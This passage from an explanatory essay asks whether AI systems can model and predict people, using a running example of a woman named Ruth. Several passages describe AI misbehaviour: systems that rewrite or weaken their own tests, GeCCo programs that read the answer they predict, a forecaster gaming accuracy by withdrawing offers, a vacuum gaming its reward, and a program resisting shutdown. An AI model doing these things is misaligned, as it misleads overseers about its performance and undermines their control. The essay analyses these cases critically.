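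2. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code and whatever its makers know about its surroundings. A utility function, which gives every outcome a score, states its goal.
3. The searcher works systematically through possible proofs about possible rewrites.
4. As soon as it proves that making a certain rewrite now will bring more utility than searching on, the machine makes that rewrite.

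The machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher. In *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, Schmidhuber notes that even a rewrite that destroyed the searcher would be optimal by the machine's own criteria, because the machine would first have proved that it had no better use for the searcher.

However, the guarantee depends on the axioms being true. Suppose the goal is to forecast replies to job offers correctly, and the axioms include the false statement that people always take the better-paid job. The machine could then produce a valid proof that it should look only at pay, but its forecast for Ruth would be wrong.

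A rewrite may also be useful even if nobody can prove it. Humans and machines can both change a program, see whether it works better, and restore the old version if it doesn't. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* claims that if no rewrite is provably useful and globally optimal, humans won't find one either, but that would follow only if humans needed proofs too. They don't, and working without proofs doesn't require the special insight into consistency that Lucas and Penrose attributed to humans.

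### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system tries to produce better coding agents, and since each agent consists partly of code, a better one should also be better at rewriting itself. The loop runs as follows:

1. An archive begins with a single agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files.
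2. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at coding problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
4. It edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
5. The child attempts some coding problems. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score. If not, the system discards it.

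After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the problems it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

The original editing tool could only display or replace a whole file. The agents rewrote it to show selected lines and replace a single phrase. They also learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a language model choose the best. Two of the winning agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only its current best agent would have discarded them and never produced the winner.

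OpenAI's auditors later found faulty tests and signs of memorised answers in SWE-bench Verified, so neither 20 nor 50 percent is a reliable measure of ability. The rise is better evidence, because the same language model took the same kind of test before and after. But some of the rise is probably luck, since the system chose its best agent by score. On the 50 Polyglot exercises used in the search, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent, but nearly a third of that gain disappeared on the full set. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

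Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. Performance improved at first and then levelled off, which suggests that the agents in the full system had become better at improving themselves.

The language model, though, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout the SWE-bench run, and the system never changed its weights. People chose the goal and the tests, and they wrote the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, which the agents could not edit. On the scale above, the system mainly edited its tools and workflow. This shows that the first scaffold had left much of the language model's existing ability unused.

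A later system gained even more from changes to its scaffold. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, observed that earlier systems changed an agent after looking at one failed attempt at one problem. One failure may be an accident, but if the agent fails at two problems in the same way, its tools are more likely to be at fault. If another agent solved the problem, the difference between the two attempts is a clue to what went wrong. Their system makes both comparisons. It raised the Polyglot score of a fairly small language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8 to 93.3 percent without changing the model. But people devised the comparisons, so the improvement procedure was still largely a human design.

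A system like this could in principle learn to predict people, but that would be harder than learning to repair programs, because it can test a repair in minutes and would have to wait six years to test a forecast of whether Ruth will still have a job by then. It could practise on old surveys instead, though the Fragile Families Challenge had only 2,121 families to learn from. A system that tried thousands of rewrites on the same families would soon find some that scored well by luck.

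### What the laboratories report

Companies that build language models already use them to build more. Claude accounted for over 80 percent of the code accepted into Anthropic's products and systems as of May 2026, according to a company figure in an essay that Chen and colleagues cite. According to the same essay, the part of the work that still depends on people is choosing which research problems matter.

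Anthropic measured this figure itself, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The share of code a model writes is also a poor measure of its share of the research, because ten thousand routine lines count for more than ten that contain a new idea, and people may have specified exactly what the routine lines should do. Chen and colleagues use the essay to frame their survey but decline to treat it as evidence. They add that outsiders see only what the laboratories choose to publish, so any survey may miss the most advanced work. The figure is good evidence that models write a great deal of code for their developers, but not that a model has taken over the work of improving itself.

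### What no rewriting can compute

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that, in one precise sense, a machine can't escape the limits on ordinary programs by rewriting itself.

Let D be a collection of yes-or-no questions, possibly infinite. Let A be a source of answers that the machine may consult, such as a database. The notation

D ≤_T A

means that some program with access to A answers every question in D correctly. Now let E be any further source, such as a teacher or an experiment, and write A ⊕ E for the two together. Lu's resource-accounting theorem concerns the machine's whole history, with every rewrite of its code, its tests and its method of improvement, provided that a computer could carry out each step by consulting A and E. If the whole process answers every question in D, then

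D ≤_T A ⊕ E

and if A was already enough to work out E's answers, then D ≤_T A.

An ordinary program can imitate a self-rewriting machine step by step. When the machine replaces its instructions, the program follows the new ones without changing its own. So whatever the self-rewriting machine can decide, some program that never rewrites itself could decide from the same sources. In particular, a machine can't solve the halting problem by rewriting itself.

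If Ruth's choices in all possible situations followed a function that no algorithm computes, a self-programming system would therefore be as unable as any other to compute them all, unless it could consult a source that already had the answers. But the theorem has little bearing on her actual life, because she will make only a finite number of choices. Some program contains the complete list, just as some program contains next week's lottery numbers, but it is hard to know which one.

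Lu also stresses that the theorem does not limit practical improvement. A machine might store the answers it has worked out and so become faster every day, without ever answering a question that was beyond it at the start. The added speed could determine whether someone gets a forecast in time to use it.

### Learning from one's own output

A machine that learns only from data it generates faces a different limit. Suppose the hospital's agent estimates that 70 percent of people like Ruth decline. If it simulates a million such people, about 700,000 will decline, and a successor trained on them will learn the same 70 percent, even if the real rate is different.

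Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, state the general result. Let Q be the probabilities that the present model gives to its possible outputs, and R those of its successor. If the successor trains on the model's output with the usual penalty, −log R(X), its average penalty is

E[−log R(X)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

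H(Q) measures how varied the model's output is and does not depend on the successor. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

With small samples, the result is worse than a copy. If each generation learns only from N examples produced by the one before, its output loses on average 1/N of its variety. With a hundred invented people per generation, the loss is 1 percent each time. After enough generations, the agent will predict either that everybody declines or that everybody accepts, depending on chance.

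The paper's title also claims that self-improvement and the singularity are not near unless machines build explicit models of how things work. But the paper's results apply only to a loop in which the machine's own output is the only standard, and Zenil and colleagues say that many self-improving systems are not like that. A chess program that plays against itself generates all its games, but the rules decide who wins. Proof checkers and software tests also check a machine's work independently of the machine's own evaluation. The results don't apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine either, because it was tested on benchmarks.

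The outside signal also doesn't have to make up a constant share of the data. Suppose real people supply half of the data for the first update, a third for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. In the simple model that Zenil and colleagues use, the original error falls to a half, a third, a quarter, and so on towards zero, even though the share of real data also shrinks towards zero. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, the total correction is too small, and the error never falls below half its original size.

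A test on 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a string of zeros and ones, compared learning from one's own predictions with learning from new evidence. A program saw eight digits, picked a rule that fitted them, and then added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. When it took the extra digits from its own predictions, it got 54 percent of the later digits right, hardly better than guessing. When it received true digits from random positions, it got 99 percent. When it could request the digits on which its candidate rules disagreed most, it got 100 percent and found the correct rule sooner. In all three cases its chosen rule fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so the program that learned from itself had no sign that anything was wrong. Understanding humans is harder, because the correct rule was always among the program's candidates, and nobody has such a list for human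 beings.

Language models show a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues report that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback mostly fail and sometimes make their answers worse. When nine models revised their own literary translations, fluency improved more, and more consistently, than accuracy.

A subtler danger is that a system that can rewrite its tests may make them easier. If the hospital's agent could choose the people it was tested on, it might learn to choose those who have never moved house. Its score would rise even though it knew no more about Ruth than before.

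### Three tenths of a bit

Even an honest test can't get more out of the data than they contain. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose that half of the people who receive an offer like Ruth's accept it, and that everything the machine has, including its training, carries 0.3 bits about each person's answer. However the machine rewrites itself, its forecast comes from those data. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then says that

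I(choice; forecast) ≤ I(choice; data) = 0.3

where I stands for the information that one thing carries about another.

A limit on information is also a limit on accuracy. If a forecaster is right about each person with probability p, the uncertainty that remains is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The binary entropy h(p) is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 1. Data that carry 0.3 bits leave 0.7 bits of uncertainty, and h(0.81) ≈ 0.70, so no program using those data can be right more than about 81 percent of the time.

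Now suppose the present program is right 65 percent of the time and its predictions are equally uncertain for everyone. Since h(0.65) ≈ 0.93, it uses only about 0.07 of the 0.3 bits. Without any new facts about anyone, rewriting the program might raise its accuracy to 81 percent and remove nearly half of its errors.

However, 81 percent is the most that 0.3 bits could allow, and the data may allow less. It depends on how the clues are spread. If every record contains a moderately good clue, the ceiling is 81 percent. But suppose that 30 records in 100 show that the person has just signed a long lease, which settles the matter, and the other 70 contain nothing useful. These data also carry 0.3 bits on average. The best program gets the 30 right and guesses the rest, so it scores

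30 + 70/2 = 65 percent

and no rewriting will improve it. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't reveal whether a program has room to improve. It helps to look at its confidence, because a program that is certain about some people and has no idea about the others may already be at its limit.

In practice, nobody knows in advance that the figure is 0.3. If a rewritten program reaches 75 percent on new people, the data must carry at least 0.19 bits. If it stays at 65 percent, the data may contain no more information, or the rewriting may have been poor. Yan and Rahal raised this difficulty about ceilings in general.

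The room for improvement can be large. In another experiment, Zenil and colleagues gave several programs the first 16 digits produced by each hidden rule and asked for the next 64. A small neural network trained only to predict the next digit got 54 percent right. A program that searched for all the rules compatible with the 16 digits and averaged their predictions got 75 percent. With digital twins, an ordinary regression also got two or three times as much out of people's records as the language model did.

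### Raising the ceiling

To get past 81 percent, the machine needs to learn something new about the people. If it asks them a further question, the information adds up as

I(choice; data and answer) = I(choice; data) + I(choice; answer | data)

The last term counts only what the answer adds to the data already held. Suppose asking people how often they see their parents adds 0.4 bits. The total is now 0.7 bits, and the ceiling rises to about 95 percent if the clues are evenly spread.

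A new question doesn't always bring new information. Lu gives an example that amounts to a guessing game. Somebody thinks of three digits, each 0 or 1. The machine may pick one or more of the digits and learn whether their sum is odd or even. It asks about the first and second, then the first and third, then the second and third. The answers are even, odd and odd. The digits could still be 1, 1, 0 or 0, 0, 1, because the third answer followed from the other two. Asking about the first digit alone instead would have settled it. Many of the 500 questions put to the people the digital twins were based on may have been redundant in much the same way.

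A self-programming agent could learn to ask better questions. Lu tested this with 12 hidden digits and a program that kept revising its own list of questions. Halfway through, he changed which cases came up most often. On average over the course of the questioning, the revised lists made the answer certain in 50 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for a list that stayed the same. But a simple rule written in advance, which picked each question based on the current cases, did slightly better at 53 percent and needed far less computing.

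Experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit the existing records equally well. Suppose that everyone in the hospital's files has her mother and her friends in the same town. In one equation, candidates decline because of the distance from their mothers, and in another, because of the distance from their friends. Both equations make the same predictions for everyone in the files, so a machine can't find out which is correct by rewriting its program. Their predictions for Ruth differ once her mother moves to Bath, because Bristol is then close to her mother and far from her friends. The hospital can't choose where candidates' mothers live, but an agent that had noticed the problem could look for candidates whose mothers had moved.

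These theorems don't require a human to collect the new information. An agent could write the questionnaire, pay for the travel records, or ask people to wear a sleep sensor. Zenil and colleagues point out that a highly autonomous system could keep interacting closely with the world, and might be better than people at designing experiments.

The machine may still be unable to collect some information. Suppose Ruth has made up her mind and told nobody, and everything the machine can observe is the same whichever way she has decided. Lu proves that no program can then be sure of the right answer. The proof needs no theory of computation. The program receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. A single truthful message from Ruth, or a glimpse of her looking at flats in Bristol, would be enough to reveal her decision. But she may not send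 the message, and she may prefer that nobody watch what she looks at.

A machine can also exceed the ceiling without gaining any knowledge, because the data-processing inequality assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the choice. If the hospital withdraws its offer from everyone the machine expects to decline, none of them will take the job, and those forecasts will all count as correct. A self-programming system rewarded only for accuracy might find this method before it finds a better questionnaire.

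### Which objections does this weaken?

Self-programming weakens the argument that machines can't model people because people can't write the models. The Darwin Gödel Machine found tools that no human had written for it, and a later system might find new learning procedures, or even cognitive models that no psychologist has thought of. So far the evidence concerns only coding, and humans designed the training procedure for the underlying language model. Self-programming also wouldn't refute Landgrebe and Smith's broader claim that complex systems are beyond any mathematics, whether humans or machines do it.

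A machine's ability to rewrite its own program also weakens objections based on the poor performance of present methods, since a machine with a better method might learn more from records like those used to build the digital twins.

Rewriting its own program does not give a machine facts that nobody recorded. A better program could not have found Lola's elderly neighbour in a survey with no questions about neighbours. A self-programming agent might have thought to add such questions, which would have helped with the next child like Lola, but what Ruth's mother told her when she was nine cannot be recovered. Some tacit knowledge is easier to recover, because skilled people are still at work and an agent could arrange to film them.

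Rewriting its own program also doesn't enable a machine to predict chance events, such as the month in which a couple conceives. New measurements might make some of these events predictable, but that gain would come from the measurements rather than the rewriting.

It is less clear whether a machine could learn what human experiences are like by rewriting its program. A machine that has never felt homesick could keep rewriting itself to predict homesick people more accurately and still not know what homesickness is like, just as Mary could predict what people would say about red without knowing what it is like to see it. Rewriting would give the machine that knowledge only if running the right program were enough to have experiences, which nobody has shown.

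## Can machines write better theories of human behaviour than people do?

Psychologists usually write their cognitive models by hand, which takes a lot of time and ingenuity. Language models can now write them too, as short computer programs. A psychologist can read these programs line by line, whereas nobody can read a theory in the billions of numerical settings that produce Centaur's predictions. A self-programming system might one day develop its own theories of people by writing such programs.

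The method works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers give the language model a description of an experiment and a simple starting program, such as one that gives every option the same probability.
2. The language model proposes a change. It might add a line that raises the value of an option after a win.
3. A standard fitting procedure adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that the program leaves open, until it gives as much probability as possible to the choices people made.
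4. The researchers' software scores the program on held-out choices, which the fitting procedure didn't use.
5. The best programs go back to the language model with their scores, and it proposes further changes.

The language model searches for the form of the equation, and the fitting procedure for its numbers. In the toy equation about Ruth's job offer, the language model would have included the journey to her mother, and the fitting procedure would have found the value of *b*.

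### Adding a habit

Suppose that Ruth is choosing between two slot machines, A and B. From her wins and losses so far, a program estimates that she values A at 0.65 and B at 0.40. It turns these values into a probability with the formula

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = s × (value of A − value of B)

The parameter s is her choice sensitivity. If s is 0, she chooses at random, and if s is large, she nearly always takes the option she values more. With s = 4, x is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the program gives A a probability of 0.73.

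Ruth chose A last time. The language model now proposes that people tend to repeat their last choice whatever the outcome, and adds a habit term of 0.5 to x. This raises x to 1.5 and the probability of A to 0.82.

If Ruth chooses A again, the habit term raises the log-likelihood (the natural logarithm of the probability the program gave to her actual choice) by 0.11, from −0.31 to −0.20. If she switches to B, the term lowers it by 0.39, from −1.31 to −1.70. The term therefore helps overall only if she repeats her choice in more than about 78 percent of rounds like this one.

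A single repeat can't show that she does. A better score on the rounds used for fitting can't show it either, because the fitting procedure could always set the habit term to zero and get the old program back. An extra parameter never lowers the best possible score on those rounds, and it usually raises it a little even when it describes nothing real. Suppose that Ruth has no such habit and the first program is right about her, but she happens to repeat in 17 of the first 20 rounds. The habit term gains

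17 × 0.11 − 3 × 0.39 ≈ 0.7

In the next 20 rounds she repeats 14 times, and the same term now costs

14 × 0.11 − 6 × 0.39 ≈ −0.8

The improvement came from a run of luck, which could be detected only by testing the term on rounds not used in the fitting. If the term had kept its advantage on those rounds, including it would have been justified.

### Beating the standard models

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) presented CogFunSearch in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*. They adapted it from FunSearch, which *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* introduced for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. Cognitive models suit this approach because a computer can quickly score any program that assigns probabilities to people's choices. Castro and colleagues used data from three species, including humans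 and rats, doing a classic task in which they learn which options bring rewards. Scientists had already worked extensively on modelling this task, but CogFunSearch's programs predicted the choices better than the best existing models.

Milena Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Generating computational cognitive models using large language models*, described a similar system called GeCCo. It gives the language model the task instructions and some of the participants' data, then feeds back how well each program the model proposes predicts behaviour. They tried it on four sets of human data, covering decisions, learning, planning and memory, and reported that its programs matched or beat the best specialised models in the literature.

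AlphaEvolve, the program that found a faster way to multiply matrices, has also produced a theory of how people play rock-paper-scissors. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used 129,087 choices by 411 people, who played 300-round games against computer opponents that each followed a pattern an attentive player could exploit. AlphaEvolve's theory, written as a program, predicted people's moves significantly better than a model that Wang and colleagues had built from established theories of learning in games. It did about as well as a neural network, which can fit almost any pattern but is very hard to interpret. Another specialist might have written a stronger model than Wang and colleagues, who extended earlier work themselves because most existing models don't cover repeated play against one opponent.

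Wang and colleagues wanted a theory that people could read, so they chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best. It has three main parts. It keeps a table of how successful each move has been after each combination of the two players' previous moves. It counts how often the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors. It also tends to repeat its own last move, like the habit term in Ruth's case.

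They also had language models play the same games. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, and the programs that best described them tracked what the opponent tends to play after a given move. This helps against an opponent who always plays rock, then paper, then scissors. Each move comes up a third of the time, so counting moves doesn't help, but tracking what follows rock soon reveals that paper comes next. A person could still learn to win from the table of payoffs, but probably more slowly. This fits the finding that people eventually exploited the opponents' patterns about as well as the better language models did, but took longer.

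### Programs that cheat

A program can also break the rules of the experiment by reading the choice it is supposed to predict, which lets it be right every time without explaining anything. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes a system called DisCo that rejects such programs. A valid program must always give the same output for the same input, and it may not use the current choice or anything that happens later. DisCo tests the last rule by scrambling the later rounds and checking that the earlier predictions stay the same. It also removes parameters that duplicate one another or hardly differ between people.

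Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on three tasks. In the planning task, a person chooses a symbol that usually leads to one of two screens, where she makes a second choice and may win money. In the learning task, the best of three options changes every 15 rounds. In the memory task, people say whether they have seen a word before. DisCo fits each person's parameters to the first half of her choices and predicts the second half, so everybody shares one equation but has her own numbers. The score is

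BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of choices, and L the probability that the program gives to all the choices together. Lower is better, and with 100 choices each extra parameter costs ln 100 ≈ 4.6 points. These are the average scores on people who played no part in the search:

| Task | Best standard model tested | DisCo, starting from almost nothing | DisCo, starting from that standard model |
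|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

DisCo's programs did better in every case, but the standard models were fairly basic, and those for the planning task were simplified versions of the published ones. The result shows that a machine can improve on textbook models, though not that it can beat a team of psychologists with the same data and plenty of time.

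When Kwon and colleagues switched off both the validity rules and the pruning of parameters in one version of the planning search, the average score appeared to improve greatly, falling from 221 to 158. But 17.8 percent of the accepted programs gave different outputs for the same input, and 2.5 percent used the choice they were supposed to predict. The parameters could also lose their meaning. With the rules in force, people with higher IQs tended to have slightly higher choice sensitivity, in line with earlier research. In one run without the rules, the score was much better but the correlation had the opposite sign.

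Kwon and colleagues also ran GeCCo on the same tasks, and on each task only three of its five runs ended with a valid program. Some of the invalid programs used a person's response to predict that same response, and others miscalculated their own scores, for example by using probabilities that didn't add up to one. GeCCo lets the language model change the scoring code, while DisCo keeps that code fixed. This is a small, real example of the risk that a system able to rewrite its own tests may make them easier, though nothing suggests the language model was trying to cheat.

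On the memory task, even GeCCo's valid programs scored about 838. A program that gave every answer equal odds would have scored about 69, so GeCCo's programs must have been very confident and often wrong. Kwon and colleagues suggest that GeCCo overfitted because it used all of each person's data during the search. Since they designed the rival system and chose the test, the comparison is weak evidence of how well GeCCo works when its own designers use it.

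### Working backwards from a wrong answer

In most of these experiments, people pick from two or three options. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used a much more open-ended task, the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People can get this wrong in many ways, and LeGris and colleagues examined whether their mistakes also follow rules.

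LeGris and colleagues gave a language model a program that solves a puzzle and one person's wrong answer to that puzzle. The model proposed changes to a few lines of the program. A computer ran each changed program and kept it if it produced the same wrong answer, though in larger grids the output could differ by one or two squares. The programs reproduced 49.1 percent of 7,402 wrong attempts. Trying every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million changes, reproduced about half as many on the puzzles where they compared the two methods.

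In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples, where the odd shape is on the right, but not the third. About 21 percent of the mistakes that the programs reproduced fit some of the examples but not all. On the puzzles that had solutions written by people, the programs that reproduced mistakes were also 19 percent shorter on average than the correct ones. The method tends to shorten programs, but when the language model had to reproduce correct answers, the programs were only 5 percent shorter. People apparently often settle for a simple rule that fits enough of the evidence.

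This is a promising account of why people go wrong, but the 49.1 percent does not measure successful prediction, because the language model was given each wrong answer before it wrote the program to explain that answer. The method could not predict which mistake Ruth would make on a new puzzle. The general finding that people stop at the first simple rule that seems good enough might help to predict her mistake, but that would need a separate test.

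### Guessing the next move

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, did use programs to predict what people would do next. Their system, ROTE, observes somebody moving around a small grid that contains walls and coloured blocks. A language model writes many short programs that might explain the moves, such as "go up if possible, otherwise down". ROTE then weighs them by

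P(program given the moves) ∝ P(moves given the program) × P(program)

where shorter programs start with a higher probability. Suppose that there are six possible moves at each step, and that ROTE gives 90 percent to the move a program predicts and 2 percent to each of the others. Whenever one program is right and another is wrong, the odds shift by a factor of 45 in favour of the first. After two such moves they have shifted by a factor of 2,025, so ROTE can sometimes settle on a program after seeing very little.

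To test ROTE, Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out ten simple scripts. Another 25 people watched the first 20 moves of a performance and predicted the next five. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as these human predictors. It was more accurate on some repetitive patterns, but the humans were much better at anticipating someone who was patrolling the grid clockwise or moving all the pink blocks into a corner.

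The ten people were following scripts, so the test favoured a system that looks for scripts. Much of daily life is scripted, and such a program might well predict Ruth's route from the station to the hospital in Leeds. It is much less likely to predict her decision about Bristol, which she has never had to make before.

### Where do the ideas come from?

Machines have written models that fit people's choices better than standard human-made ones, at least on a few small and well-studied tasks, but the ideas in these models look familiar. Learning from rewards and keeping track of an opponent are both old theories, and psychologists reported in 2009 that people tend to repeat their last move in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can draw on existing theories of strategic behaviour because it has trained on so much text. That text may include papers about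 the same tasks. Testing on new participants doesn't remove this advantage, because the language model may still have taken the theory from a paper.

DisCo's best program for the learning task is a real alternative to the standard model, but it relies on an idea that people had already used. The standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to wins and losses, while DisCo's program explains them by how quickly people forget the value of options they haven't chosen lately. Its own prediction is that when the best option changes, people will be slower to switch to the new one the longer they have gone without choosing it. The neuroscientists Makoto Ito and Kenji Doya had used this kind of forgetting in 2009 to model the choices of rats.

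Human theorists also build mostly on old ideas, so it would be unfair to dismiss the programs for doing the same. DisCo's results even suggest that established theory can hinder the search, which did better on the learning and memory tasks when it started from almost nothing than when it started from the standard model. The preprint *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* claims that this approach has already produced new insights into how people and animals learn. Still, none of these programs has changed how psychologists think about a subject as much as prospect theory changed the study of risky choice. The programs are already very good at improving equations, but it is too early to say that they write better theories than people do.

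### Is the mind becoming less mysterious?

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, is more interested in what language models' similarity to us might teach us about the mind than in the theories they write. In the Mindscape podcast episode *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), he argues that their cognition is more like ours than people suppose. In an article that Neuroskeptic quotes and discusses in *AI and Human Self-Understanding* (2026), Sripada suggests that language models and people may have converged on some of the same principles. If so, finding out how the models work could show us how we work, and abilities that once seemed mysterious might "begin to yield their secrets". He worries that we may then lose some of our awe at the human mind.

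Neuroskeptic, a neuroscience blogger, shares the hope but not the worry. An explanation is disenchanting when it shows that something was simpler than it looked. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, kept up a conversation mostly by repeating what people typed with small changes, and it loses its charm once we know this. But researchers who look inside modern AI models find as much complexity as the models' behaviour suggests, and Neuroskeptic expects the same of human minds. The blogger adds that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has inspired awe even though there is nothing metaphysically mysterious about the machine that helped to produce it.

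The evidence that people and language models work alike is mixed. In rock-paper-scissors, the programs for people and for the better language models had the same main parts but tracked the opponent differently. Even with refitted parameters, the program for people predicted the language models worse than the programs for those models did. In the ARC puzzles, language models, like people, settled on rules that were too simple, especially with less computing time, but the two groups tended to fail on different puzzles. A full explanation of how a language model plays or reasons might therefore be only a rough guide to how Ruth does.

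As with Centaur, a good fit doesn't reveal the mechanism. LeGris and colleagues measured how often their method finds a program that reproduces an answer but isn't the one that produced it. They created 148 wrong answers by altering correct programs, so they knew which program had produced each one. When they allowed three changes, the search found a program that reproduced the answer in 99.3 percent of cases, but it was the true program in only about two-thirds of them. With real people nobody knows the true program, and the search could well find it less often. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe their programs as hypotheses and don't claim that they show how people decide.

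This objection applies just as much to models that psychologists write by hand. A machine may even help, because it can find several explanations where a person might have stopped at the first. Researchers need new evidence to choose between them. They could test the two accounts of the learning task by varying how long an option goes unchosen before it becomes the best one. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus et al., 2026) suggests recording brain activity too, since two programs that predict the same choices may predict different brain activity beforehand.

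### Has any system improved itself this way?

None of these systems used the models it wrote to improve itself. In the rock-paper-scissors study, the search improved the theory of how people play but did not change Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the programs.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, came a little closer, because they trained the language model itself. Given a choice between gambles, the model wrote out some reasoning about how people would respond, then forecast the share who would pick each option. The closer the forecast was to the real share, the higher the reward. After training on 13,102 such problems, its typical error on new ones was about 12 percentage points. That was no better than the same model achieved when trained in Centaur's way, without writing any reasoning, but it now gave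 explanations that psychologists could examine. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with the choices of an imaginary agent that always took the gamble with the higher average payoff, the explanations changed to match. Learning about people did change the model, but the researchers chose the data, the reward and the training method, and the model didn't use what it had learned to change how it learns.

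Jagadish and colleagues propose a more autonomous system that would invent experiments, simulate the participants with a program like Centaur, write models of the results, and use another language model to select the findings interesting enough to pursue. A resulting theory might describe Centaur better than it describes people, so the researchers would test the most promising theories on real participants and use the results to correct the simulation. They expect people to keep choosing the questions, designing the language in which the system describes experiments, and collecting the human data.

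Even that system would mainly improve its theories and its simulated participants. To improve itself through a theory of people, it would have to use the theory to change its own program. The hospital's agent would do this if it worked out for itself that candidates weigh the distance to their parents, rewrote its questionnaire and training procedure to account for that, and made better forecasts about the next candidates as a result.

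## Does aligning an AI system require that it fully understand people?

Suppose Ruth has an AI agent that answers her mail, books her travel and pays her rent. The better it predicts her decisions, the more it can do without asking her. But a con artist can predict people too, so Ruth would also want the agent to be aligned, meaning that it pursues what she intends or values. If alignment required a full model of her and nobody could build one, she would be wise to stop using the agent.

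Denning comes close to this view. He thinks machines can't read the context people leave unsaid, and infers that reliable alignment may be impossible. Landgrebe and Smith also deny that machines can understand people, but they conclude that it is hyperbole to say hyperintelligent AI systems will one day "switch off" mankind.

### Danger or safety?

Unstated context does cause trouble. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, so the machine always drove backwards.

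This programmer didn't need a machine that fully understood him, however, since a sensor on the back would probably have been enough. A machine that misses some context will make mistakes, as a new employee does, and how much they matter depends on the task and whether anyone can catch them in time. Denning's conclusion that reliable alignment is impossible also requires that some of these mistakes will be serious and that nobody will be able to prevent them. That is plausible for the networks of fast-moving agents he worries about, but it doesn't follow from the existence of tacit knowledge.

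Landgrebe and Smith rely on the claim that machines will never have a will, because nobody can model a will mathematically. According to the University at Buffalo announcement of their book, every AI application also depends on human intentions, even one that produces random outputs, so AI will never become uncontrollable. But the vacuum cleaner depended on human intentions too, and it still did something nobody intended. Landgrebe and Smith themselves complain that AI-generated code too often causes outages, and cite those at Amazon in March 2026.

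Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that an outage is not a takeover. But a machine doesn't need a will to resist control. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A program that selects whichever action best achieves its goal may stop people from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death. Nobody knows how capable such a program would have to be to pose a serious danger, and an argument that machines can't reach human-level intelligence doesn't show that less capable ones are safe. Simon agrees with Landgrebe and Smith about the limits of current AI systems, but ends his review by saying that he is "still afraid".

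### The same choices, opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even a full model of Ruth, if anyone could build one, would not solve the problem of alignment. They examine inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes what people do and infers what they value. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the machine can already predict every choice perfectly.

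They describe a person with two functions. The reward function R gives each option in each situation a score for how much she values it. The planner p covers everything that turns her values into actions, including her reasoning, habits and biases. Together they produce her policy π, which states what she does in every situation:

p(R) = π

The machine knows π and has to work out R. Suppose that these are three of Ruth's choices, with scores that fit them:

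| Situation | What she does | What she could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The job in Bristol | Declines it (1) | Accepts it (0) |
| Her mother rings during dinner | Answers (1) | Lets it ring (0) |
| A free Sunday | Visits her mother (1) | Goes walking (0) |

At least three explanations fit:

- Ruth has the values in the table and is perfectly rational, so she always takes the option with the highest score.
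- Ruth has the opposite values and is perfectly anti-rational. Declining the job scores −1 and accepting it scores 0, and she always takes the lowest score.
- Ruth has no values at all. Every option scores 0, and her planner is just a list of what she does.

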